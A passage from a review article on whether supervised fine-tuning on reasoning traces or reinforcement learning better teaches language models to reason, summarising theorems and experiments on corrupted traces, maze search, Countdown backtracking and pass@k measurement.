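Hou and colleagues also prove a version of their argument for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has one attention layer, which sets how much weight each word of the prompt gets, and it trains for a single update. Each question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer corresponds to one clue in the prompt. The model can already match each clue to its answer, so it only has to learn to give weight to the clues and ignore the filler words.

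In the SFT data, one answer to each question is common and the rest are rare. RL rewards the total probability of all correct answers, so it treats them equally. After training, each model answers an ordinary question incorrectly with probability at most $\log K/K$.

In the generalization test, the prompt contains only one clue, so only one answer is right. If $p$ is the share of the question's SFT examples that used this answer, then

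$$\text{error}_{\text{RL}}=O(K^{-3}),\qquad \text{error}_{\text{SFT}}\;\begin{cases}=O(K^{-3}) & \text{if } p\ge 1/\log K\\ \ge 1/2 & \text{if } p\le 1/K\end{cases}$$

Here $O(K^{-3})$ means that the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $K^3$. RL succeeds whichever clue appears, while SFT succeeds on well-represented answers but fails at least half the time on very rare ones. For $K=100$, the thresholds for "well-represented" and "very rare" are about 22 percent and 1 percent, and the theorem does not cover answers between them.

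The result supports balancing the data more than enlarging it, because $p$ is a share, not a count. Eight times as many traces from the same source should contain eight times as many examples of a rare method, but its share stays about the same. In this model, a larger sample helps mainly when the smaller one missed a method entirely. Because the shares add up to 1, at most four of a hundred answers can reach 22 percent, so SFT could never meet the condition for all hundred.

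The theorem also makes learning easier for RL than it is in practice, because the update uses the exact expected reward over every correct answer, including those the model would almost never produce. A real run with eight attempts per question learns only from the answers the model samples.

### What counts as the same amount

When SFT gets one trace for each RL attempt, it has more usable text than RL had. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, RL never produced a correct attempt on about 7,400 of the questions. The roughly 59,000 attempts at those questions, more than 40 percent of the total, gave RL no differences in reward to learn from, while SFT trained on a trace for each of them. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the same number of traces could change the model much more.

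Matching total compute would change the comparison again. SFT's best traces required a complete RL run and then a new round of sampling, with up to 128 attempts at a hard question, so SFT used more total compute than RL and ended up with about the same scores. Traces from an existing teacher take less compute for the person who uses them, but only because someone else has already trained the teacher. Chu and colleagues matched the compute of the two training runs, whereas *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* matched questions and updates.

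Some studies match the two methods in more than one way. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It compares SFT on another model's traces with a form of RL that mixes such traces with attempts by the model being trained. When both methods used the same amount of outside trace data, RL peaked at 89.5 percent accuracy and SFT at 83.2. When both trained for the same number of steps, SFT improved faster at first, but RL later overtook it.

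## Does imitation copy the procedure of reasoning or only its surface?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which predates the use of long reasoning traces, showed that small open models could learn to sound like ChatGPT without gaining knowledge. A student model trained on reasoning traces could similarly learn to write "wait" and "let me check" without learning to check anything. Researchers have since tested this by damaging the traces before training on them. Students can still learn from traces with a surprising amount of damage, but pretrained students gained little or nothing from traces whose steps were out of order or unsound throughout.

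A student model that had copied the procedure would use the intermediate results it writes down, so a different result would lead to a different next step. It would also recover from its own mistakes, including ones its teacher never made, and still work when someone altered the problem. If it had copied only the surface, it would reproduce the phrases and length of its teacher's reasoning but do none of these things. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) includes samples of text that has only the surface of reasoning. One contains the sentence "But wait, let me check it again" and settles on an answer without ever stating the problem.

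Tests on altered problems give mixed evidence about whether imitation copies the procedure of reasoning. Lin and colleagues' student models still solved 86 percent of card-game hands after the face cards changed value, so models trained by imitation can pass this kind of test. But in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues note that small fine-tuned models are brittle when problems are altered, and ask whether their gains come from format rather than reasoning.

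### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. In a blind comparison, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Imitation training reproduced ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did too 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent before training. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list in 83 percent of those cases. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. When one imitation model was asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content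 was completely wrong.

The model failed partly because its training data had too few questions like those in the test. When the researchers trained the same base model on ChatGPT's answers to such questions, it scored 27 percent. They concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already knows.

ChatGPT's answers did not include long records of how it reached them, so the earlier students had little reasoning to copy. Newer students can train on such records, and they start from much stronger base models. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7 to 56.7 percent. AIME problems require a correct numerical answer, so a confident tone that might mislead a crowd worker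 can't explain the gain. The model clearly learned more than style, though we can't tell from the scores what else it learned.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

To find out, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, and damaged them in different ways. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The last column is the average score on four mathematics tests, including the two shown.

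| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Intact | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Other traces, all with wrong answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 50% of digits corrupted | 87.6 | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits corrupted | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits corrupted | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
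| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because AIME has only 30 problems and a single problem changes the average by 0.8 points. The larger contrast is convincing, because students kept more than half of the gain when 70 percent of the digits were corrupted but lost all of it when the steps were out of order.

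The student trained on shuffled steps clearly copied the surface of reasoning. It wrote longer responses than the student trained on intact traces and used more of the phrases typical of reasoning, but the phrases alone didn't make its reasoning better. More than 92 percent of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider, and it referred back to cases it had never introduced. The student trained on traces without these phrases kept about two thirds of the gain, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them.

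Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The digit experiment supports this less than it appears to. If 70 percent of digits are replaced at random with a digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37 percent of the time, because some replacements happen to be correct, while each wrong digit appears only 7 percent of the time. A model that learns these frequencies would still favor the right digit. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the traces carry no information about arithmetic, which would explain the collapse to 2.7 percent. The content of the steps may therefore matter, even though the student can learn from traces with many wrong digits.

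Shuffling also damages more than structure. A step that uses $x=4$ makes sense only after the step that finds $x$, but in a shuffled trace, results appear before their derivations. The student can't learn from such a trace that later steps depend on earlier ones, which is part of what makes a trace a procedure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that students learn how steps build on each other than that content is unimportant.

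*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) also suggests that performance depends on the intermediate results in a trace. In one experiment, stripping the traces of everything except numbers and symbols left only sequences of intermediate results, but performance barely changed.

### Scripted second thoughts

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) had a model add the phrases instead of deleting them. They first identified four kinds of "pivot", a phrase that marks a change of direction, in 17,000 successful reasoning traces. For example, "Wait" can mark the discovery of a mistake, and "What if" can introduce another approach. They then told GPT-4o, a model without special training in reasoning, to solve problems using these pivots. They kept 18,242 traces that reached the right answer and prepared an equally large set from DeepSeek-R1.

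Training on either R1's traces or the scripted traces improved all three student models, which had 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model more than tripled its AIME 2024 score with either set. Models trained on the scripted traces performed nearly as well as those trained on R1's, and sometimes matched them. Lippmann and Yang infer that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns, and they report gains even from scripted traces altered to reach wrong answers.

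But their prompt instructed GPT-4o to test intermediate results, weigh alternatives and backtrack as much as possible, and the filter then removed its failures. The resulting traces can therefore contain real checks as well as the wording of checks. The main comparison also doesn't include a student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions to the same questions, so it doesn't separate the effect of the pivots from the effect of the worked mathematics around them.

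Li and colleagues' results suggest that the pivots contribute little, since removing them lowered performance by only about three points. But something in the longer form does seem to help. When they trained the same model on short solutions from a public dataset, its MATH500 score fell from 84.8 to 70.4.

Similar vocabulary is weak evidence about whether a student model has copied its teacher's reasoning procedure or only its wording. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a distilled model used connecting words and humanlike expressions about as often as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The student would show this resemblance whether it had copied the whole procedure or only the words.

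### Wrong answers in a familiar style

Several teams have found that traces with wrong final answers make good training data. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether such traces could train models better than correct solutions written by people. They trained small models on human solutions, on right-answer solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT, and on wrong-answer solutions from the same model. The table gives the highest accuracy each small model reached during training, in percent. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

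| Student and test | Human solutions | Model's wrong answers | Model's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | – | 21 | 38 |

The advantage over human solutions is large on GSM8K. On MATH500 it comes to ten problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

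Chandra and colleagues propose two reasons why traces with wrong answers help. The first is that these traces are mostly sound. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from the Gemma teacher and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with right answers, four had fundamental flaws. In one of these, the model counted the same course selections more than once and still arrived at the correct total, 9.

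The second reason is that text from a related model is closer to what the student would write itself. On the mathematics problems, Gemma-2-2B started with a training loss of 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on the larger Gemma's solutions, whether or not the answers were right. To test this explanation, the researchers had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Accuracy rose from 17 to 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37 percent for Gemma-2-9B. The paraphrases were the best training set for Gemma-2-9B. However, they were only slightly more probable under the base model than the originals, so they may also have helped by making the steps clearer. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* similarly reports that small models learned less from a stronger model's polished answers than from answers they had generated themselves.

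Training on flawed reasoning lowered accuracy even when the style was familiar to the student model. Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its correct ones. As the flawed share rose from zero to 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the accuracy of the student, Gemma-2-2B, on MATH500 fell from 23 to 18, 14, 12 and 8 percent. The base model had scored 12 percent. The flawed solutions were about as close to the student's own style as the correct ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. If the student had learned only the style of the solutions, training on flawed ones should have worked as well as training on correct ones.

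Ren and colleagues' experiments with the number game Countdown give further evidence that the content of traces matters. Training on traces with right answers led to about twice the accuracy of training on traces with wrong answers, even though the wrong ones came from the same teacher and followed the rules of the game.

### Traces from another maze

Reasoning steps written in natural language are hard to check for validity. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly visits the candidate cell with the lowest total of distance already traveled and estimated distance left. The trace records every cell that A\* adds to its list of candidates or finishes with, so a program can check each entry.

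The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random values, so they had no earlier abilities to draw on. Some learned from the correct path alone, some from the A\* trace followed by the path, and some from "swapped" traces, where each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's trace. A later experiment repeated this with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved by models trained only on mazes made with Wilson's algorithm.

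| Model | Training data | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch | Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

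The small model trained on swapped traces gave a correct path through the maze more than 80 percent of the time, even though it first wrote out a search of some other maze and none of its traces were valid. With a different type of training maze, the model trained on swapped traces scored 95.4 percent on open caves, compared with 62.1 percent for the one trained on correct traces. A second training run gave a similar result.

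How an irrelevant trace could help is unclear. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that this state need not match what the tokens mean as English. But in the swapped data, the trace was unrelated to the maze, so nothing in training encouraged the model to record anything about the maze there. The model may instead use the extra steps to work on the maze internally, whatever tokens it writes. Consistency also seems to matter, because adding a small share of swapped traces to correct ones lowered accuracy, while larger shares eventually raised it again.

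Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results for the pretrained model as largely consistent with the others. On the three types of maze in the table, training on paths alone worked at least as well as training on swapped traces, so there is no sign that the irrelevant traces helped. Swapped traces look effective only in comparison with the untrained Qwen model, which solved 1.3 percent of the first type. Correct traces raised the score on long corridors from 78.2 to 99.3 percent, so the meaning of the trace mattered for the model that most resembles an ordinary distilled student.

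Even correct traces didn't teach the small models an algorithm that works on any grid. In a separate experiment, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8 percent of new mazes with traces in that range, but only 16.2 percent of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Another model often ran out of tokens on grids with no maze in them, which should have been the easiest problems, and solved only 5 of 100.

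Valmeekam and colleagues say that the model learned the algorithm's style without its mechanism. Their check is strict, though, because one illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid. Among correct solutions to the longest mazes, 51.8 percent had a fully valid trace. An A\* trace of that length contains roughly 800 operations, so if errors were independent, the model made about one error every 1,200 operations. An error rate that low is much closer to following a procedure than to copying its style, even if the procedure failed on unfamiliar grids.

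### Two readings of success with damaged traces

A student model that improves after training on damaged traces may have learned only their form, and that form may itself raise scores, for instance by making responses longer. Alternatively, the form may have triggered an ability the base model already had. In that case, the student would have copied only the surface of the traces but would still be reasoning, using its own procedure.

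Li and colleagues' experiment with corrupted digits fits the second explanation well. The student can't have learned reliable arithmetic from traces in which most digits were corrupted, so it must have relied largely on its pretraining. The small amount of training needed also supports this explanation. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, report notable gains from fewer than 920 examples. Li and colleagues got about the same improvement when they updated fewer than 5 percent of the model's parameters.

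If traces mainly trigger abilities the student already has, damaging them should matter least on problems the student can nearly solve. Chandra and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. Right and wrong answers were almost equally useful on grade-school mathematics, but right answers were far more useful in Countdown, where the base models solved nothing without examples in the prompt. The same idea would also explain why imitation did so little for factual knowledge in 2023, since a model can't recall a fact it never learned, whatever style it imitates. But the comparison between tasks is imperfect because Countdown requires one exact equation, and a trace that misses the target may simply contain less worth learning.

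Triggering can't explain the gains in the small maze models, which had no pretraining and still benefited from irrelevant traces. The form of the traces, or the extra computation that came with it, must have been enough. There is also some evidence that distillation adds new internal mechanisms. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* compares the internal activity of Qwen models before and after fine-tuning. It identifies patterns linked to reasoning that appear only in the distilled models, and reports that they can be used to steer a model towards overthinking or more direct answers. If so, these patterns affect how the model reasons and don't merely accompany certain words.

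### Does reward training do better on the same tests?

All these experiments damage the traces before training. A more direct test of backtracking would damage a trace while the model is writing it, for example by inserting a mistake, and measure how often the model finds and fixes it. Running the same test on an RL-trained copy of the base model would show whether reward training produces better recovery than imitation. Ren and colleagues' sample responses from imitation-trained models include both real recovery and empty checking, but there are too few to show how common either is.

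The maze experiments compare how often traces are valid after imitation and after RL. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their trained models and got these results on each model's own type of maze. The last two columns count only the traces that led to correct paths.

| Traces in the earlier training | Mazes solved before RL | Mazes solved after RL | Valid traces before | Valid traces after |
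|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first maze type | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Correct, second maze type | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped, first maze type | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |

RL improved the answers every time, but it never repaired the swapped traces and made one set of valid traces much worse. The reward did not directly favor traces that a reader could follow. Better answers after RL therefore do not prove that the written steps produced them.

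*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) tests whether 14 models write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. For the RL-trained teachers, trace length had a correlation of 0.64 with human difficulty. The distilled students matched people less well, and the paper concludes that they had copied the length of the teachers' traces without the logic behind it. This is evidence that imitation can lose something RL-trained models have, but a sensible trace length doesn't show that a model uses what it writes. The teachers and students also differ in more than their training method, so the gap can't be attributed to RL alone.

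## Can rewards teach a search procedure that examples do not?

A worked solution usually leaves out the steps that failed. In the number game Countdown, a player might have to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a clean solution with three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. But a player who begins with 74 − 44 = 30 and 24 + 36 = 60 can make only 90, 30, 2 or 1,800 from the remaining 30 and 60. That player has to undo a step, and the clean solution doesn't show how.

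The same paper gives a search trace for this puzzle. The trace lists five possible first moves, including 74 − 44 = 30, and continues from that one with 36 − 24 = 12. It then tries 24 other operations, including the dead end with 30 and 60, before returning to 30 and 12 and finishing with 30 − 12 = 18. Training on such traces gives the student model examples of what to do after a wrong move.

In theory and in small experiments, RL can teach a model to recover from dead ends even if its demonstrations included no dead ends. But this requires that the model already recover occasionally by chance. SFT can teach the same skill if the demonstrations include dead ends.

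### The cost of never seeing a dead end

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) analyze how much of a disadvantage clean demonstrations can be in a simplified model of reasoning. The model has to find a path through a graph from a source to a particular leaf. The path from the source comes to a fork with $W$ branches, each a chain of $K$ pairs of points that ends in a leaf. $L$ parallel edges connect the two points within a pair, and a single edge connects each pair to the next.

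The model's next move depends only on the edge it has just traveled, not on the target, so it can learn how to move along a branch but not which branch is right. After pretraining, it picks at random among the edges at its current point, including the one it just traveled.

SFT then trains the model on shortest paths, which always lead forward from the fork to the right leaf. After this training, the model always keeps going forward once it is moving forward. The examples contain no moves back towards the fork, so SFT doesn't change the probabilities of those moves. With five parallel edges, a model that has just crossed a pair on its way back can take one edge that continues towards the fork or five that turn it around. If it turns around, it keeps going until it reaches the same wrong leaf again.

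RL starts from the same pretrained model. An attempt earns 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for its length. Attempts end only at the target, so they all earn the 1 eventually, and only the length penalty distinguishes them. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to keep going in both directions, forward to a leaf and then straight back to the fork if the leaf was wrong. Their Theorem 4 gives the expected number of steps to the target:

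$$\text{RL: }\Theta(WK)\qquad\qquad\text{SFT on shortest paths: }\Theta(WL^K)$$

Here $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to". The cost of SFT is exponential in the length of a branch because the model needs an unbroken run of lucky choices to get out. (For a fixed $L$, the recurrence in their proof grows slightly faster still, by a factor of $(L+1)^2/L$ per pair.)

With three branches, three pairs per branch and five parallel edges, the formulas give an average of 36 steps for the RL model and about 3,200 for the SFT model. The pretrained model would need about 440 by the standard formula for random walks, so in this setting, fine-tuning on clean demonstrations makes the model worse at searching.

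By Theorem 5, if SFT uses the RL-trained model's traces instead of shortest paths, the student also needs only $\Theta(WK)$ steps. Those traces go into wrong branches and come back out, so the student gets examples of both. The exponential gap therefore comes from the content of the training data, not from imitation itself. It is weak evidence against distillation from a reasoning model, whose traces usually include backtracking.

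The gap also depends on the model having no memory. Wei and Kim show that if a separate program stops the model from using the same edge twice in the same direction, the SFT model needs $\Theta(WKL)$ steps, which is still more than RL needs but no longer exponential.

As in Hou and colleagues' theorem, the update uses an exact average, which a real run can only estimate from samples. An attempt can also run until it reaches the target, whereas a real run cuts attempts off at a token limit. Wei and Kim expect that such a limit could replace the length penalty, but they don't prove it. Their only experiment is a simulation of the same graph with 15 branches of 15 pairs, in which the RL model reached the predicted 900 steps.

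### A supply of new paths

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, also study paths through a graph, but their model takes the target into account. They assume that its next move depends only on the target $i$ and the current node $j$. They prove that SFT then does best by copying the frequencies in its examples:

$$P(\text{next}=k\mid i,j)=\frac{N_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{k'}N_{i,j,k'}}$$

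$N_{i,j,k}$ counts how often a training path to $i$ went from $j$ to $k$. If paths to node 9 went from node 4 to node 7 eight times and to node 2 twice, the model chooses node 7 with probability 0.8. If no path to node 9 passed through node 4, the loss does not depend on what the model chooses there. Other examples may show that 4 leads to 7 and that 7 leads to 9, but the loss does not require the model to combine these facts.

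The RL reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 for any other. Without a KL penalty, the loss in each round is identical to the SFT loss on the correct paths the model has just generated. So here too, the two methods differ in their data, since SFT reuses a fixed set of paths while RL keeps generating new ones.

Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on paths between about 20 percent of the reachable pairs of nodes in a 100-node graph, then tested it on the rest. More SFT on the original paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while RL raised it. But the paths used in RL were both new and generated by the model, so the comparison doesn't show which property helped. SFT on new random paths between the same pairs would help separate the two.

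Wang and colleagues also prove that RL keeps reducing the variety of the model's paths in expectation, even after the model solves every training pair. In the experiment, the model ended up with a single path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. A KL penalty preserved more variety but limited the model's accuracy.

Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the value of each possible move, got better results on new pairs and preserved the variety of paths. However, it worked only with feedback on every step, and its accuracy fell to almost zero when it learned from final outcomes alone.

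### Copying a search and then improving it

A conventional search program can also produce traces with dead ends, so the demonstrations don't have to come from RL. For *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues wrote 12 simple search programs for Countdown and ran them on 500,000 puzzles. They trained one 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the search traces and another on clean solutions to the same puzzles.

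The programs reached the target in only 57 percent of the traces, so the first model was trained on far fewer correct solutions. It still solved 51 percent of new puzzles, compared with 26 percent for the model trained on clean solutions.

Repeatedly fine-tuning the search model on its own correct traces improved it by another 5 points, and a form of RL improved it by about 6. The similar gains are consistent with Wang and colleagues' result that rewarding correct paths amounts to SFT on the model's own successes. After this training, the models solved about 4 percent of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve.

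The comparison with clean solutions was uneven because the search model could try many combinations within one response, while the other model had only one attempt. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation at test time. The backtracking model wrote one long trace. The direct model, trained only on correct paths, made many separate attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right.

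The direct model did better on Countdown, where both models had 17 million parameters, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, where both had 38 million. Qin and colleagues found that the Countdown backtracking model had copied the weaknesses of the search in its examples. That depth-first search solved only 57 percent of the training puzzles, while the Sudoku program solved 98 percent. Making the Countdown backtracking model larger, up to 144 million parameters, did not improve it, while the direct model improved with size. Leaving one step out of each written search brought the backtracking model about level with the direct one, so some of the written search was unnecessary.

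After RL, the Countdown backtracking model outperformed the original search program. Qin and colleagues trained it with GRPO on the same puzzles used in SFT, and it solved nearly 70 percent of 200 test puzzles. The standard error was about 3 points, so its lead over the program is unlikely to be chance. The puzzles it solved also overlapped less with the program's than before RL, which suggests that it had changed how it searched.

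After GRPO, the direct model solved 82 of the 200 puzzles on its first attempt. It could already solve all 82 before RL when given up to 64 attempts. But its attempts became so alike that extra attempts no longer helped much. In this experiment, the demonstrations taught the model to search and the reward improved that search, but the reward didn't teach the direct model to backtrack.

### Moves the model must already make

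Whether a reward can teach backtracking depends on how often the model backtracks before training. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, state two conditions under which RL makes a particular reasoning step more common. The model must already take the step in some attempts but not in all of them, and attempts that include it must succeed more often than those that don't. If $p$ is the share of attempts with the step and $\Delta$ is the difference in success rates, the share of successful attempts with the step exceeds $p$ by

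$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\text{overall success rate}}$$

Suppose a model backtracks in 2 percent of its attempts and succeeds in 30 percent of those, but in only 10 percent of the others. Backtracking then appears in 5.8 percent of its successful attempts, so training on successes makes it more common. If the model never backtracks, none of its successful attempts include backtracking, so training on them doesn't make it more common, however useful it would be. In Wei and Kim's graph, the pretrained model sometimes heads back to the fork by chance, so RL can strengthen that behavior.

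Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a similar difference between two pretrained language models. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same RL method. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama only about 30. From the start, Qwen checked its results and backtracked more often than Llama, which rarely did either before or during RL.

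The researchers then briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces that contained backtracking and other problem-solving habits, and ran RL again. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original result. As controls, they fine-tuned Llama on traces with no reasoning or with meaningless filler of the same length. After RL, those versions reached only 30 to 35 percent, so longer responses alone didn't explain the gain.

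Before RL, training on traces with wrong answers worked as well as training on traces with right answers, as long as the traces contained the same habits. When Chandra and colleagues trained small models on Countdown with SFT alone, traces with right answers led to about twice the accuracy of traces with wrong answers. Both results make sense if RL can later correct a model's mistakes but has difficulty starting a habit the model lacks.

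In a model first trained on all four habits that Gandhi and colleagues studied, RL strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target. This makes sense for a short arithmetic puzzle, but rewarding long proofs might strengthen different habits.

### Putting known skills together

A model can use known steps in a new order by searching or by feeding the result of one skill into the next. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented functions that transform strings of text and asked a model to nest them. Kong and colleagues reused the task and added rules for which earlier results go into each step. They first ran SFT on correct traces, then RL with a reward for the correct final string. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

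| Training | Familiar combinations of three | New combinations of two | New combinations of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT covering all functions | 83 | 30 | 22 |
| The same, then RL | 98 | 67 | 55 |
| SFT with four functions missing | 84 | 24 | 15 |
| The same, then RL | 96 | 52 | 36 |

RL helped much more on new combinations than on familiar ones. It helped less when SFT had left out some of the functions, even though RL used all of them. The table doesn't include a model that received more SFT instead of RL, so some of the gain could come from training longer.

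The choice of RL training tasks also matters. Kong and colleagues started with an SFT model that solved 4.8 percent of new four-step problems. After 300 training steps of RL on single functions, it solved 14.8 percent, compared with 42.6 percent after the same amount of RL on three-step combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar limit in mathematics, where RL on two separate skills usually improved both but rarely enabled a model to solve problems that required them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks, which also improved the individual skills.

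Researchers disagree about whether the model needs examples of combined skills before RL begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the problems are chains of calculations in which each result feeds the next. When SFT included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains with three to five parts. When SFT included only the separate calculations, RL brought no improvement. The paper notes that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

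Kong's first condition suggests one possible explanation. RL can reward a model for chaining two skills only if the model occasionally does so without having seen an example. Measuring how often each starting model solved a combined problem before RL would test this.

### How much carries over to large models

Most of these results come from models far smaller than the ones in the mathematics experiments, and all of the puzzles are unusually well defined. For example, a Countdown game with four numbers has 1,152 possible search paths, and a program can check any answer perfectly. Wei and Kim's model doesn't take the question as input. Their theorem proves that clean demonstrations can leave a model unable to search efficiently, but it doesn't show how often this happens to a language model already trained on many kinds of problem solving.

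Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web pages and found that backtracking and checking were rare. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the four habits than the 3-billion-parameter Llama but still seldom backtracked, so greater size alone didn't make backtracking common in that model family. Pretraining data for newer base models may include many more reasoning traces, in which case RL could start without special examples.

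They also tried to teach the habits through pretraining. They had another model rewrite mathematical documents rich in these habits, trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text, and then ran RL on Countdown. Llama performed about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on similar documents without the habits improved little. The habits therefore carried over from general mathematics to the game, which is better evidence of a reusable procedure than improvement after practice on Countdown itself would be.

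Kong and colleagues compared solutions to 643 problems from ordinary mathematics by Qwen3-4B and a later version trained for long reasoning. The later version combined short sequences of steps in more varied ways, as their theory predicts for RL. But more variety doesn't show that the model can solve new kinds of problems, and comparing two finished models can't separate the effect of RL from other changes in training.

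## Does either method give a model abilities it did not have?

A model's score can rise because it solves new problems or because it solves the same problems more reliably. After RL, the direct model in Qin and colleagues' Countdown experiment solved on its first attempt only puzzles that it could already solve before RL with more attempts. In most experiments with larger open models, RL likewise makes the models more reliable but enables them to solve few new problems, and they often lose the ability to solve some old ones. Distillation from a strong teacher tends to enable them to solve more new ones. But in at least one 2026 experiment, RL clearly gave a model abilities it did not have before.

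### Counting the problems a model can solve

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model's score on a test is the average pass@k over the test's problems.

Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@64 is about 96 percent. A tuned model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest gets 50 percent on both. The tuned model scores ten times higher with one attempt, but the base model scores higher with 14 or more.

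Making only $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually sample a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. With one correct answer in ten attempts, half of all groups of five do not include it, so pass@5 is 0.5.

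A language model gives every possible response some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. Any claim about what a model can solve therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) use 256 in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its success rate on that problem is below about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. They call the average success rate on a single attempt "accuracy" and pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, "capability".

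### Base models catch up

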